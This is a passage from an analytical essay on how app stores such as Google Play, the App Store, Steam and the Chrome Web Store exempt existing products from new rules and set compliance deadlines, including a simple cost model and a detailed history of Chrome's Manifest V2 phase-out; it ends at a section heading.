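If a developer stops updating a phone app that targets Android 14, people with Android 14 phones can still find and install it. Someone with an Android 16 phone who has never had the app can't, and a direct link leads only to a message that the app was made for an older version of Android. But someone who has installed it before can reinstall it on an Android 16 phone and keep using it.

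The cut-off fits Google's security aim. Hiding the app on the Android 14 phone would achieve nothing, because the app is already subject to every restriction that phone can impose. On the Android 16 phone, the app would avoid the restrictions that depend on a newer target. Google accepts that risk for existing users because they would otherwise lose an app they rely on, while new users can choose another.

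The exemption loses value over time, even if Google never ends it, because people replace their phones and fewer potential new users can find the app. The minimum also rises. According to Google's *Policy updates* (2025), the 2025 minimums for phones were API level 35 for new apps and updates and 34 for existing apps. An app targeting Android 14 (API level 34) therefore met the rule for existing apps until the end of August 2026.

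The rules in the table's two columns create the same problem with security fixes as on the App Store. An existing phone app that targets Android 15 complies and remains visible to everyone, but if its developer wants to fix a bug, the new version must target Android 16. In a message quoted in the forum post *Issue details Your app must target Android 16*, Google warns developers that otherwise they won't be able to update the app.

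### Exempt because the account is old

Google Play also exempts older personal developer accounts from a testing rule. Anyone who opened a personal account after 13 November 2023 must run a closed test before publishing an app, with at least 12 testers enrolled for 14 days in a row, according to Google's *App testing requirements for new personal developer accounts*. The developer then answers questions about the test and waits for Google's approval. The minimum was 20 testers until 11 December 2024, when Google lowered it after developers with small audiences complained, according to an update to Gluck's *Ensuring high-quality apps on Google Play* (2023).

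People who opened personal accounts earlier don't have to do this, even for new apps they submit today. Google has set no end date for this exemption.

Shavell's argument doesn't support an exemption this broad. Finding 12 testers for a new app takes the holder of an old account about as much effort as it takes a newcomer, and the developer has no old design to rewrite. Google says that reviewing test results helps prevent malware and fraud, so it might defend the exemption by arguing that established developers have earned some trust. But the exemption depends only on the date the account was opened, so it covers a person who opened one on 12 November 2023 and never published anything, but not a careful developer who opened one two days later. It also makes old accounts valuable to anyone who wants to avoid the test.

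Applying the rule to all personal accounts and all their existing apps, though, would have required Google to process a very large number of tests, many for apps that had run without trouble for years. Google could have limited the exemption to apps already in the store, or to accounts with a clean record, and still avoided most of this work.

### Steam and games made with AI

In 2023, Valve turned away some new games with AI-generated art because it was unsure whether their developers held the rights to the art. Since January 2024 it has accepted most such games, but the content survey that developers complete before review requires them to disclose how they used generative AI. Valve shows the disclosure on the game's store page.

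Developers complete Valve's survey when they submit a game, and Valve sets no date by which developers of older games must add an AI disclosure. A game that Valve approved in 2022 therefore appears to be exempt for as long as it stays on Steam, but like every game, it must still follow Valve's rules on illegal and infringing content.

An update would end this exemption on the App Store, but it doesn't on Steam, because Valve doesn't review updates to an approved game. Valve also locks the survey once it has approved the game's build and store page. A developer who wants to change an answer must contact Steam Support, explain what has changed in the game, and tell a tester how to reach the new content. A developer who adds AI-generated voices to an old game is supposed to do this, but the ordinary update process doesn't enforce it.

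The lock also matters when Valve relaxes the rule. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* reports that Valve rewrote the form in January 2026 so that developers need to disclose AI-generated material only if it is in the marketing or "ships with your game, and is consumed by players." Developers no longer need to disclose AI tools that help programmers write code, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has 'significantly' rewritten Steam's rules*. Valve's public guide to the survey still uses the older wording, which includes code.

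Suppose a developer disclosed in 2025 that an AI tool had helped write some of a game's code. A new game made the same way needs no label, but the 2025 game keeps its label under the old, stricter rule until the developer asks Steam Support to change the survey. Players comparing the two store pages could easily make the mistake of thinking that only the older game used AI.

The disclosures depend on developers' honesty, so a missing label is weak evidence. It is even weaker for a game that Valve approved before 2024, because nobody asked its developer the question.

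### How an exemption runs out

Shavell warns against exemptions with no time limit where the harm grows. American power plants built before 1970 escaped the stricter standards of the Clean Air Act, and decades later many were still running and produced most of the industry's air pollution. The exemption made less sense each year, because old plants became more expensive to maintain while pollution controls improved. He would have limited the exemption's duration or required owners to show why it should continue. He does not object to a permanent exemption for a house too close to the road, because moving it will always cost a lot and bring little benefit.

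Security rules for apps are more like the power plant rules, because attackers keep finding new weaknesses in old software. Google raises its target level every year, which tightens the exemption for old apps. Apple has a process for removing apps that developers have stopped updating.

Under Apple's *App Store Improvements*, Apple lists an app for possible removal as outdated only if its developer has not updated it for three years and people have downloaded it "extremely few times" or not at all over a rolling 12 months. Apple emails the developer, who has 90 days to submit an update and can also appeal. If neither succeeds, Apple removes the app from the store, but existing users keep a working copy and can still make in-app purchases. The developer can bring the app back at any time by submitting an acceptable update. Apple immediately removes apps that crash on launch.

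Developers originally had 30 days to update an outdated app before Apple removed it. Apple extended the period in April 2022 after many complaints, as MacRumors' *Apple Gives Developers More Time to Update 'Outdated' Apps Before Removal* describes. Developers objected that their apps still worked, that even a small update could take a lot of work, and that some apps are finished. The extra 60 days gave them more time to do the work, but did not address the objection that some apps need no more updates.

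Apple's download condition makes more sense as a way to clear clutter from the store than as a way to reduce harm. Removing an app that almost nobody wants affects very few people. But an insecure app with a million new users a year can do far more damage than one that nobody downloads, and only the unpopular app meets the condition for removal.

Even a popular old app can lose its place, because Apple also evaluates existing apps against its current review guidelines and asks developers to fix any breach. A developer who updates an outdated app to keep it listed loses the conditional exemption. The new version must meet every upload requirement Apple has introduced since the previous version, even if the developer didn't want to change anything.

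## Grace periods: how long existing products get to comply

When a store changes a rule for everyone, it usually sets a single deadline for all existing products, which can follow the old rule until then. Apple sets separate deadlines for outdated iPhone apps by emailing each developer, who then has 90 days to update the app. The length of a grace period can determine what happens to a product. A developer may replace a banned feature with something similar if given six months, but delete it if given only one.

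### How Google Play sets a deadline

Google Play has the most regular system of the four stores, with policy changes announced in batches about once a quarter. In 2026, Google announced them on 28 January, 15 April, 15 July and 29 October. It also emails developers, but in the July email it left them to work out which changes applied to their apps.

Google (2026) gave developers "at least 30 days" from 15 April to comply with new and updated policies, and its *Policy announcement* (2025) from the previous October uses the same wording. Thirty days is twice the EU's basic minimum for changes to a platform's terms. But Google makes this promise in its announcements, not in its distribution agreement, so it could allow less time for a future policy without breaking the contract.

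Google gives no grace period for changes it labels "clarifications", because in its view the rule hasn't changed. In July 2026, for example, Google clarified that its rules on user data, including the need for consent, also apply when an app uses another company's AI. A developer who had been sending users' messages to an outside chatbot without asking them, and who thought the rules allowed it, got no time to fix the app.

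Google lists upcoming rules on a public page, with the announcement date and deadline for each. In early December 2026, five of these rules shared a deadline of 27 January 2027, so a developer affected by several could deal with them all in one update.

New apps often have to comply earlier than existing ones. The Thai personal-loan rule in Google's *Policy announcement* (2026) requires a lender's store listing to show who provides the loan, the maximum interest rate and all fees. It applied to new apps immediately and gave existing apps 35 days. A similar rule for India, announced on 30 October 2025, gave existing apps 90 days. The longer period makes sense because a Thai lender mostly had to edit some text, while an Indian lender had to be on a government list of approved lending apps and could not control how long the government took to add it.

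Because new apps have to comply immediately, nobody gains by rushing one out before the deadline.

### The contacts rule, step by step

Many Android apps ask for READ_CONTACTS, a permission to read the user's whole address book. With Android 17, Google introduced the Contact Picker, which lets the user share only the contacts an app needs. On 15 April 2026 Google announced that apps written for Android 17 or later must use the picker unless it can't support their core function. A game that lets players invite a friend would have to switch, but an app that blocks spam calls could keep the permission because it has to recognise every saved number.

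To keep the permission, a developer has to file a declaration. According to Google's *Understanding restricted permissions with minimum scope alternatives*, it must name the features that need the address book and explain why the picker isn't enough. Already having a custom contact-picking screen doesn't count as a reason.

Google's general guide, *Declare permissions for your app*, warns that reviewing such a declaration may take several weeks, during which the new version stays unpublished. A developer with an urgent bug to fix can remove the permission and publish within hours, but then the feature that depends on it stops working. While a required declaration is missing, Google blocks every change to the app, including changes to its price. Even an old test version that the developer forgot to deactivate can trigger the block.

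The original deadline was 28 October 2026. Developers had 196 days to comply and could read the full wording in advance in Google's *Preview* of the policy. But Google's *Boosting user privacy and business protection with updated Play policies* scheduled the automated checks that warn developers about contacts problems for 27 October, one day before the deadline.

Between mid-July and mid-August, Google moved the deadline to 27 January 2027. Developers now get 287 days' notice in total, including three months of automated warnings. Google gives no reason for the change on its deadlines page, though the one-day gap would have been a good reason. Developers can also get an automatic 30-day extension, according to *Google Play Contacts Policy 2027 for Capacitor* (robingenz, 2026), a guide for people who build apps with the Capacitor toolkit.

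According to the guide, the switch takes more work than it seems to because on phones older than Android 17, the system's contact picker gives the app a person's display name but no phone number or email address. An app that has to run on old and new phones therefore needs a different approach, such as asking the user to pick one phone number instead of one person.

A developer whose app targets an older version of Android doesn't have to comply with these rules yet. But Google raises the required target level every year, so the rules will eventually apply to every app that its developer still updates.

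Google sometimes moves a deadline earlier. In one version of its policy timeline, it listed 28 October 2026 as the date its child-safety standards would extend to anonymous chat apps. It later changed the date to 26 August, only 42 days after the announcement. Two related rules already had the August date, so Google may have been correcting a mistake. Either way, a developer who relied on the first date would have been two months late.

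### Text messages and call logs

On 8 October 2018, Google announced that only the app a user had chosen as the default for calls or messages would be able to read the user's call logs and text messages (Bankhead, 2018). These records can reveal whom a person talks to, and text messages often contain login codes. Enforcement would begin in 90 days.

During those 90 days, developers described uses that Google hadn't allowed for, and Google added some of them to its approved list. For others it offered a narrower tool, so an app that read all of a user's messages to find a login code could instead receive only the message with the code.

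The deadline also became less firm. On 14 January, Bankhead (2019) wrote in *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes* that Google would spend the next few weeks removing apps whose developers had neither dropped the permissions nor filed a declaration. Developers who had filed a declaration got until 9 March, 152 days after the announcement. Developers whose apps Google had already removed could resubmit them with a declaration and get the same extension.

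By April the number of apps with access had fallen by more than 98 percent, according to Samat (2019), in *Improving the update process with your feedback*. Sameer Samat, who ran product management for Android and Google Play, said that the vast majority of the apps that lost access had switched to an alternative or dropped a minor feature. He acknowledged that users lost some features they valued, but didn't say how many apps Google had removed. In a later review of Play's security, Google (2020) put the fall at 98 percent and said the remaining apps needed the data for their core functions.

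That is a very large effect for a rule with five months' notice, but developers complained about how Google had handled it. They said the form was unclear and answers took too long, and they suspected that no human had read their appeals. Samat replied that people reviewed every sensitive decision, and promised clearer emails and a bigger appeals team. The 90 days also had to cover Google's review of tens of thousands of submissions. If a developer files a form on day 60 and the store takes four weeks to answer, the developer has two days left to act on a refusal.

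Approval under the rule wasn't permanent either. In July 2026 Google withdrew one of the permitted uses, in which an app confirms a user's phone number by calling it and then looking for the call in the log. Apps that do this have until 27 January 2027 to find another method.

### Apple's account-deletion rule

In June 2021 Apple added a rule to its review guidelines that any app that lets people create an account must also let them delete it in the app. Apple's *Account deletion within apps required starting January 31* (2021), published on 6 October, set the start date and gave developers 117 days to comply. On 22 January 2022, nine days before the deadline, *Deadline for in-app purchase and account deletion requirements extended* (2022) moved it to 30 June because of "the complexity of implementing this requirement".

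Under Apple's *Offering account deletion in your app*, developers must erase a user's account and its data, including posts and photos shared with others, except for anything the law requires them to keep. Deactivating the account isn't enough. The rule also covers guest accounts that an app creates automatically. An app whose database wasn't designed to handle deleted users might need months of work to comply, although Apple accepts manual deletion if the app tells users how long it will take.

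Extending the deadline this late gave five more months to developers who had done nothing, and no benefit to those who had paid for weekend work to be ready by 31 January. Developers who see this may reasonably start later next time. Google's extension for text messages was better designed, because developers had to tell Google what their apps did with the data before they got any extra time.

Apple applied the rule only when developers submitted an app or an update, so the deadline had no immediate effect on apps that nobody updated.

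### Trader status: blocking updates, then removing apps

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to collect contact details from businesses that sell through them. Article 30, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, gives a platform 12 months to get these details from businesses that were already using it on 17 February 2024. After that, the platform must suspend any business that hasn't supplied them. Because the law set this grace period, Apple couldn't extend it.

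Apple could still choose what to do within the 12 months. Its list of requirements shows that it blocked updates to apps without trader status for the last four months, then removed the apps that still lacked it when the 12 months ended. According to MacRumors' *Apps That Didn't Add 'Trader' Contact Info in the EU Removed* (2025), Apple had warned developers several times, and the apps could return once it had verified the missing details. ProPakistani's *Apple Hits EU App Stores With the Biggest Mass Removal of Apps* (2025) reports that the tracking firm Appfigures counted more than 135,000 removed apps.

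Blocking updates first gives developers a strong warning while their users lose very little. But only developers who try to publish something get the warning. A developer who had finished an app in 2021 and moved on could easily have missed four months of blocked updates, then lost the EU listing in February. The block also delays security fixes, as Apple's other upload requirements do.

### Two deadlines for Chrome extensions

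On 1 October 2018 Google banned Chrome Web Store extensions from containing obfuscated code, which is deliberately scrambled to make it hard for people to read. Google said that such code made review harder and appeared in more than 70 percent of the malicious and rule-breaking extensions it blocked. The ban applied to new extensions immediately. Developers of existing extensions had 90 days to comply and could still publish updates during that time. In early January, Google would remove any extensions that still didn't comply.

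Honest developers could easily meet this rule because they already had the readable version of their code and only needed to upload it. Some had scrambled their code to stop competitors from copying it. Google answered that the code runs on the user's own computer, where a determined competitor could unscramble it anyway.

Google announced its affiliate-advertising policy for extensions in March 2025 and began enforcing it on 10 June, about three months later. Online shops often pay a commission to whoever sent them a customer, whom they identify by an affiliate code in the link or a small file in the browser. The policy allowed an extension to add its own code only if the user got a direct and transparent benefit, such as a discount or cashback. A few months before the announcement, a YouTube creator had accused PayPal's coupon extension Honey of replacing other people's codes with its own,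 even when it had found the shopper no discount.

| Rule | Notice for existing products | Extension | Sanction | Reason for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai personal loans (Google Play) | 35 days, from 28 January 2026 | None | Google's usual enforcement | Borrowers should see the lender, the interest and the fees |
| Contacts permission (Google Play) | 196 days, from 15 April 2026 | 91 days, to 27 January 2027 | Google's usual enforcement, which can include blocking updates | Apps should see only the contacts they need |
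| Text messages and call logs (Google Play) | 90 days, from 8 October 2018 | To 9 March 2019, for developers who filed a declaration | Removal | These records are very sensitive |
| Account deletion (App Store) | 117 days, from 6 October 2021 | 150 days, to 30 June 2022 | Rejection of new apps and updates | Users should control their personal data |
| Trader status (App Store, EU) | 12 months, from 17 February 2024 | None | No updates from 16 October 2024, removal from 17 February 2025 | EU law requires it |
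| Obfuscated code (Chrome) | 90 days, from 1 October 2018 | None | Removal | Reviewers can't easily read scrambled code |
| Affiliate advertising (Chrome) | About three months, to 10 June 2025 | None | Google's usual enforcement, up to removal | Users should benefit from affiliate codes and know about them |

All three extensions were for rules that could require developers to rebuild part of an app. Stores gave no extra time for rules that required only information or code the developer already had. Seven cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that stores misjudge engineering work more often than paperwork.

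### How long a grace period should be

No store publishes a formula for choosing a compliance deadline. The simple model below uses invented numbers to illustrate the tradeoff between the harm existing products do before the deadline and the burden a shorter deadline puts on developers.

Let h be the harm per day from existing products that still follow the old rule, and let T be the number of days in the grace period. Waiting then costs h × T. Let C₀ be the cost of compliance if the store allows no time at all, including emergency work, broken features and apps that developers abandon. The cost falls as developers get more time, quickly at first and then more slowly. A standard way to write that is C₀·e^(−T/τ), where τ (tau) sets the speed. After τ days, the cost is down to about 37 percent of C₀. The store wants the T that makes the total as small as possible:

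total cost = h·T + C₀·e^(−T/τ)

One more day of waiting is worthwhile as long as it saves more in compliance costs than it adds in harm. The saving from one more day is (C₀/τ)·e^(−T/τ). Setting this equal to h and solving for T gives the best length:

T* = τ·ln(C₀/(h·τ))

If h·τ is at least C₀, even the first day of waiting isn't worth it, so the best grace period is zero.

Suppose C₀ is $300,000, τ is 30 days and the old products do $2,000 of harm a day. Then h·τ is $60,000, a fifth of C₀, so the best notice period T* is 30 × ln 5, or about 48 days. The total cost is then about $157,000, compared with $300,000 for no notice, about $170,000 for 30 days and about $195,000 for 90 days. Missing the best date by a couple of weeks therefore adds little to the total, but giving no notice nearly doubles it.

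The best grace period falls from 90 days when the harm is $500 a day to zero when it is $10,000 a day. This fits the 42 days Google gave for child safety in anonymous chat apps and the 287 days it gave for contacts, though Google has never said that it reasons this way.

It is less clear that slow developers should get longer. Raising τ from 30 to 90 days, with everything else the same, shortens T* slightly, to 46 days. Each extra day helps slow developers less, so it does less to justify the harm.

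In the model, developers start work when the store announces the rule, but many won't. If they all wait until the last fortnight, a 90-day period burdens them about as much as a 14-day one and allows 76 more days of harm. Intermediate steps, such as a declaration due halfway through, can help. Late extensions like Apple's make the problem worse.

C₀ should also exclude the loss of income that a product was never entitled to. An extension that has been taking other people's commissions loses that income when the rule takes effect, but a store shouldn't allow more time in order to protect it.

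### What bad actors do with the notice

When a store announces a deadline, people who are abusing the old rule learn how long they can continue. The owner of an extension that was taking creators' commissions in March 2025 could read Google's announcement and go on collecting until June, perhaps at a faster rate. On this view, notice helps the people the rule is aimed at.

A grace period suspends only the new rule. Existing rules still apply, and a store can act at once when it finds serious harm. Chrome, for example, disables malware without waiting for any deadline. In October 2026 Google announced a rule on AppFunctions, which let apps offer their features to AI agents. The rule includes a ban on deceiving those agents and takes effect on 14 April 2027. An app that deceived an agent to steal money before then would still break Google's existing rules against fraud.

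Suppose that, in the model, a handful of abusive products cause $1,500 of the $2,000 daily harm, and the store removes them immediately. The remaining products do $500 of harm a day, so the best grace period for their honest developers rises from 48 days to 90, and the total cost falls from about $157,000 to about $60,000.

That works when the abuse already breaks a rule and the store can find it. It works much less well for conduct the rules allowed until the change, which is often why a store needed a new rule. An app that openly collected its users' call logs in 2018 and sold them to advertisers may have complied with the store's call log rules at the time. If so, removing it during the 90 days would have been retroactive enforcement.

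A shorter deadline wouldn't have done much for that app's existing users either. Copying a call log or an address book takes seconds, so an app that wanted the data probably had it before Google announced anything. A shorter deadline mostly protects people who would install the app during the grace period. A store could protect them without shortening the deadline by hiding affected apps from new users until their developers comply, much as Google Play already does with apps that target old versions of Android. Honest developers would keep their existing customers but lose some new ones for a few months, which would hurt a small firm.

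Declarations help a store tell developers who misuse data from those who don't. In 2019, Google removed apps whose developers said nothing, and gave developers who explained what their apps did with people's messages until March to comply. A developer who was misusing messages could still file a false declaration, but Google forbids that too, and a store can punish a false declaration filed in January without applying any rule retroactively.

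## The phase-out of Manifest V2 extensions in Chrome

Google gave Chrome developers 90 days to replace scrambled code with a readable version, but moving them off Manifest V2 took far longer. Google began refusing new V2 extensions in January 2022 and removed the last existing ones on 31 August 2026. In between, it paused the plan, restarted it, and let users and companies delay the change in several ways.

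### What Manifest V3 changed

Every Chrome extension contains a file called manifest.json, which names the extension, lists the permissions it needs and declares which version of Google's extension standard it follows. A developer can quickly change the version from 2 to 3, but Chrome then applies different limits, and much of the old code may stop working.

Google set out its plans for Manifest V3 in late 2018 and released a test version to developers in December 2020, according to *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), a study from Goethe University Frankfurt. *Developers Insight On Manifest v3 Privacy and Security Webextensions* (2025) describes Google's goal as making it easy to write a secure extension and difficult to write an insecure one.

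A V2 extension could download a program from a server and run it, so Google's reviewers might approve a harmless package that later did something else. Among other changes, V3 lets an extension run only the code in its package and stops it from assembling new code out of text as it runs.

V3 also changed how extensions work in the background. A V2 extension could keep a hidden page running the whole time the browser was open. V3 replaced that page with a service worker, a script that Chrome starts when needed and shuts down when idle. This saves memory, but the extension has to restore its state each time the script restarts. Makers of ad blockers worried that ads would appear briefly before their software restarted.

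The most disputed change is to how extensions block network requests. When someone opens a news site, the browser sends requests to the site's servers and to those of advertisers and trackers. Under V2, Chrome held each request while the ad blocker's code decided whether to let it through. Under V3, the blocker gives Chrome a list of rules in advance and Chrome applies them. The blocker no longer needs to see the traffic, which is better for privacy, but it can block only requests that a rule can describe.

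Manifest V3 removed most extensions' ability to block network requests through Chrome's webRequest API, but an extension with the right permission can still use the API to watch them. This change alone therefore limits a spying extension much less than it limits an ad blocker.

Google also argued that V3 would make Chrome faster. An earlier experiment by Borgolte and Feamster, cited in *Privacy vs. Profit*, is evidence against this, at least for ad blockers. It found that V2 blockers did not significantly slow the browser.

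### The timetable

Google first planned to replace V2 by January 2023, according to *Manifest V3 Unveiled* (Pantelaios and Kapravelos, 2024). It missed that date by two and a half years. The dates below come mostly from Google's official timeline.

| Date | What Google did | What users of existing V2 extensions could still do |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Refused new public and unlisted V2 extensions | Use them as before |
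| June 2022 | Refused new private ones, which only chosen people can install | Use them as before |
| December 2022 | Paused the rest of the plan | Use them as before |
| November 2023 | Announced a new schedule | Use them as before |
| June 2024 | Began showing warnings in test versions of Chrome, and took away V2 extensions' "Featured" badges | Use them as before |
| October 2024 | Began disabling V2 extensions in the main version of Chrome | Turn them back on |
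| July 2025 | Removed the option to turn them back on | Use them on computers with a company exemption |
| Chrome 139 (August 2025) | Ended the company exemption | Stay on Chrome 138, or use leftover switches |
| Chrome 150 (mid-2026) | Deleted one of the leftover switches | Stay on Chrome 138 |
| 31 August 2026 | Removed all remaining V2 listings | Keep an installed copy on Chrome 138 or earlier, without updates |

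Until October 2024, Google grandfathered existing extensions for ordinary users on better terms than Apple offers, because a V2 extension could stay on V2 through any number of updates. The store could still deliver those updates in July 2026, according to *Google Chrome will remove older Manifest V2 extensions in August* (Schoon, 2026). A developer could therefore fix a security hole without rewriting the extension.

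In January 2022 Google also stopped developers from switching private V2 extensions to public, so they could not get round the ban by submitting an extension privately and making it public later.

Google paused the phase-out about a month before the original deadline. Some developers could not yet have complied, because V3 lacked tools that their extensions needed. Li's *Resuming the transition to Manifest V3* lists what Google added before restarting. Google created a way to run scripts that users supply themselves, without which V3's ban on outside code would have left userscript managers with no permitted way to work. It also let extensions handle tasks such as playing audio in the background, extended the lifetimes of service workers, and raised the limits on blocking rules.

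The new schedule gave developers about seven months before Google began disabling V2 extensions in test versions of Chrome. When Google later disabled them in the main version, Chrome directed users to V3 alternatives in the store and, for a while, let them turn the old extensions back on. This was unusually good notice because it reached the people who would lose their extensions while they could still do something about it.

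Company administrators could keep V2 extensions running for an extra year, until June 2025, by setting a browser policy. Google removed the policy with Chrome 139. Individuals could set the same policy on home computers, so the exemption covered more people than Google intended. In May 2024, one contributor to Google's developer forum said they would do this to keep using uBlock Origin for another year.

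The rollout was also less tidy than the dates in the table. In a June 2025 forum reply, Benz (*PSA*, 2025) explained that the change had not yet reached every user, and that developers could still load V2 extensions for testing because companies needed to maintain their own V2 extensions.

### What Chrome 150 removed

In June 2026, The Next Web reported that Chrome 150 would permanently disable uBlock Origin and every other V2 extension. Google had already done that a year earlier, so the report was wrong about what was changing.

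Chrome's code contains feature flags, internal switches that engineers use to turn functions on or off. Google had turned on the flag that disabled V2 extensions, but users who knew about it could start Chrome with it off. Google removed the flag in Chrome 150. In a note quoted by Neowin, the engineers wrote that the function had been on by default for over a year and called the remaining code "effectively-dead". TechSpot lists three more flags due for removal in Chrome 151, and Linuxiac's *Chrome Closes Another Door on Classic uBlock Origin* describes one of them as a leftover from testing.

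Most people's V2 extensions had stopped working in 2025, so Chrome 150 mainly affected a technically skilled minority who had kept uBlock Origin running. Devlin Cronin, a Google engineer, gave the reasons for the change in a comment that 9to5Google (2026) reproduces. He said the old code was complex to maintain and a security risk, and that his team had recently found several bugs specific to V2. He added that other browsers could continue to support V2.

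### How many extensions moved

Few developers switched their extensions to V3 before the pause. Pantelaios and Kapravelos, who have collected the code of 289,000 extensions over six years, found that fewer than 5 percent had switched by then. A developer on Google's forum put the figure at 21 percent in March 2023. On either estimate, most extensions still used V2. By early 2024, nine in ten new uploads used V3.

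Google's *Manifest V2 phase-out begins* (May 2024) reported that over 85 percent of "actively maintained" extensions had moved to Manifest V3. Developers disputed the figure the same day in replies to Dunk's *PSA* (2024). One cited a website's figure that 45 percent of all extensions in the store still used V2, and argued that an extension can be useful for years without an update. Another asked how Google defined "actively maintained", since whoever controls the definition can get the answer they want.

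Both figures can be right. If 55 percent of all extensions and 85 percent of maintained ones were on V3, maintained extensions made up at most about 65 percent of the store. Maintained extensions still on V2 were then at most about 10 percent of the store, while all extensions on V2 were 45 percent. Google's figure therefore excluded more than three-quarters of the extensions its plan would disable. Many of the excluded extensions probably had few or no users, but Google didn't publish their user numbers.

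Google's timeline gives no count of the extensions it removed in August 2026. The nearest figure comes from Edge, Microsoft's browser, which shares most of its code with Chrome and began its own phase-out that month. Microsoft (2026) counted only 58 V2 extensions with meaningful use in its store, and three of them had no V3 version. These figures make the transition look slightly better than it was, because they leave out extensions whose developers had already given up and withdrawn them, and they count a V3 version as a replacement even if it does less.

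### What happened to uBlock Origin

Raymond Hill, who develops uBlock Origin, built a separate V3 extension, uBlock Origin Lite, instead of converting the original. The Lite version does less, and it can't update its filters without updating the whole extension. Users also can't add their own filter lists.

In August 2024, the full version had more than 34 million Chrome users and Lite had just over 300,000. By October 2026, Lite had 21 million users across Chrome and related browsers. Chrome's prompts clearly led many people to switch to Lite, but these totals don't show how many of the full version's other users chose a different blocker, changed browsers or stopped blocking ads.

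Hill expected version 1.74, released in August 2026, to be the last to get into Google's store, according to CyberInsider (2026). He has kept developing the full extension and released version 1.77.4 on 27 November. Firefox still supports the extension, which had more than 11 million users there in October.

Google's decision also affected people who don't use Chrome. Many other browsers are built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and get their extensions from Google's store. One of them, Brave, still supports V2, but its users could no longer get updates for uBlock Origin from the store. Brave now hosts uBlock Origin and three other V2 extensions itself, and people who had installed uBlock Origin from Google's store have to transfer their settings to Brave's version. Smaller browsers may not want to run their own store.

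Users who stay on Chrome 138 can keep their ad blocker running, but they miss every security fix Google has made to the browser since the summer of 2025. Google justified the transition on security grounds, but these users are less safe than if it had let them keep the extension in current versions.

### The argument about advertising

Google earns much of its money from advertising, and it also owns Chrome and runs the store that most ad blockers depend on. Critics believe that it used a security rule to weaken products that cost it money. Proton says in *Google is finally killing uBlock Origin in Chrome for good* that the conflict of interest "couldn't be more obvious". Proton also has a commercial interest, because it sells privacy software, but that doesn't make its claim about Google wrong.

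Google replies that V3 was meant to preserve what extensions could already do while making them safer, and that the leading ad blockers all have V3 versions. Google also changed the design after ad blocker makers complained. An extension can now include up to 330,000 fixed blocking rules and add 30,000 more while running. *Privacy vs. Profit* describes the larger allowance as shared by all of a user's extensions, which is why some makers worried about people running several blockers together.

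Another complaint was that ad blockers would always be behind if they had to wait days for Google to review new rules, because advertisers and websites constantly change their methods. In May 2024 Google began approving updates within minutes if they changed only certain safe rules. In a statement that Google published in 2023, Andrey Meshkov, the technology chief of the ad blocker AdGuard, had already praised Chrome's engineers for listening.

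The limit on the number of rules may matter less than it seems. *Agentic AI* cites research that found about 90 percent of the resource-blocking rules in EasyList, a filter list that many ad blockers use, went unused in typical browsing. The loss of live decisions is harder to make up for, because no number of fixed rules lets a blocker run its own code on an unfamiliar request.

Outsiders can't observe Google's motive, but its conflict of interest would be a reason for scrutiny even if every engineer involved cared only about security. Google judged for itself whether the same security gain was possible with less harm to ad blockers, which an independent body could have checked.

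### Testing ad blockers under V3

The Goethe University researchers tested the critics' main prediction. They took four ad blockers that had both V2 and V3 versions (Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin) and ran ten copies of Chrome side by side. One had no blocker, eight each had one version of one blocker, and the last had all four V3 versions. From November 2024, every copy visited the home pages of 114 popular websites with advertising, accepted their cookies, reloaded and scrolled down. The researchers repeated this ten times and counted the ads and trackers each blocker removed compared with the browser that had no blocker.

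They found no significant difference between the V2 and V3 versions of the ad blockers. The V3 versions blocked an average of 0.04 fewer ads and 1.62 more trackers per page. The V3 version of the ad blocker Stands blocked about 26 trackers, up from about 20 with V2. uBlock Origin and its Lite version both blocked a median of about 34 trackers, far more than Adblock Plus. Results were similar on two further samples of 191 and 185 websites, and in a smaller test on Firefox. In 100 pairs of screenshots, 14 showed a blank space where an ad had been only with V3, and two showed one only with V2.

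This is good evidence that someone who installs an ad blocker, leaves the settings alone and reads the news won't notice much change. It doesn't show that the two versions are equal, because the results, judging by the reported p-values, would still be consistent with a true loss of about three trackers, or most of one ad, per page. The researchers also compared the two groups as if they had visited different websites, although both visited the same ones, which makes small differences harder to detect.

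A more important limitation is that the researchers left out sites that try to defeat ad blockers, because their measuring tools needed pages that worked normally. They also didn't test video ads or blockers with customised settings. Live blocking decisions and custom filters should help most in these cases, so critics who rely on them can accept the study's results and still object to V3.

### Whether V3 made extensions safer

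Pantelaios and Kapravelos tested Google's argument. They converted 517 known malicious V2 extensions to V3 with an automatic tool and ran them in a browser to see whether they still contacted known malicious addresses. Of these, 154 (30 percent) did. When the researchers made a further change to work within V3's rules, the number rose to 290 (56 percent).

The first figure probably overstates V3's protection. Some of the 363 failures may be ordinary conversion faults, since a converter can break any program and the researchers ran no harmless extensions through it for comparison. Their headline claim, that V3 removes 87.8 percent of the functions linked to malicious behaviour, is also doubtful, because in their own tables that figure is the share of the malicious extensions that used one function, eval.

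The second figure may understate the protection, because the test skipped the store's review. V3 makes review easier by putting an extension's code in the package, and some of the 290 might not have passed. Still, *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* found that attackers were adapting to V3 in practice. V3 makes abuse harder, but stores still need to check what each extension does.

### What the delays bought and what they cost

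The eleven-month pause led to a standard that more developers could meet. In the previous section's model of grace periods, compliance gets easier as developers get more time. For a userscript manager, it got no easier until Google added the missing tool, however early the developer started. Google had set a deadline before it finished V3, and it spent most of the pause making up for that mistake. It could have avoided the mistake by waiting to set the deadline until V3 worked for the main types of extension.

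Developers who moved to V3 early were worse off for it. In *Ongoing Manifest V3 situation* (2023), a thread on Google's forum, they described being in "limbo". V3 bugs had gone unfixed for over a year, and without a new timetable developers couldn't tell whether to stay on V3 or return to V2. Pantelaios and Kapravelos found that about 3,100 extensions switched to V3 and then went back to V2, and that 15 percent of those had left the store by the time of the study. Developers who had ignored the first deadline lost nothing and had good reason to doubt the next one.

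The delay also left users of malicious V2 extensions exposed for longer, though the conversion tests suggest that an earlier switch would have stopped only some of the abuse. Google could have reduced that exposure without hurrying honest developers by hiding existing V2 extensions from people who hadn't already installed them, as Google Play does with outdated Android apps. Instead, it kept offering them to new users for more than two years after it stopped accepting new V2 extensions, so more people started relying on software that Google had already decided to switch off.

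## Enforcement against products that had passed review

Google announced the end of Manifest V2 years before it disabled anyone's extension, but other developers have had far less warning. In October 2021 Valve told the makers of Age of Rust, a puzzle game whose items were tokens on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger), that Steam would stop carrying games like theirs. Valve had added a line to its list of things that developers shouldn't publish, without announcing the change.

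### A new line in the rules

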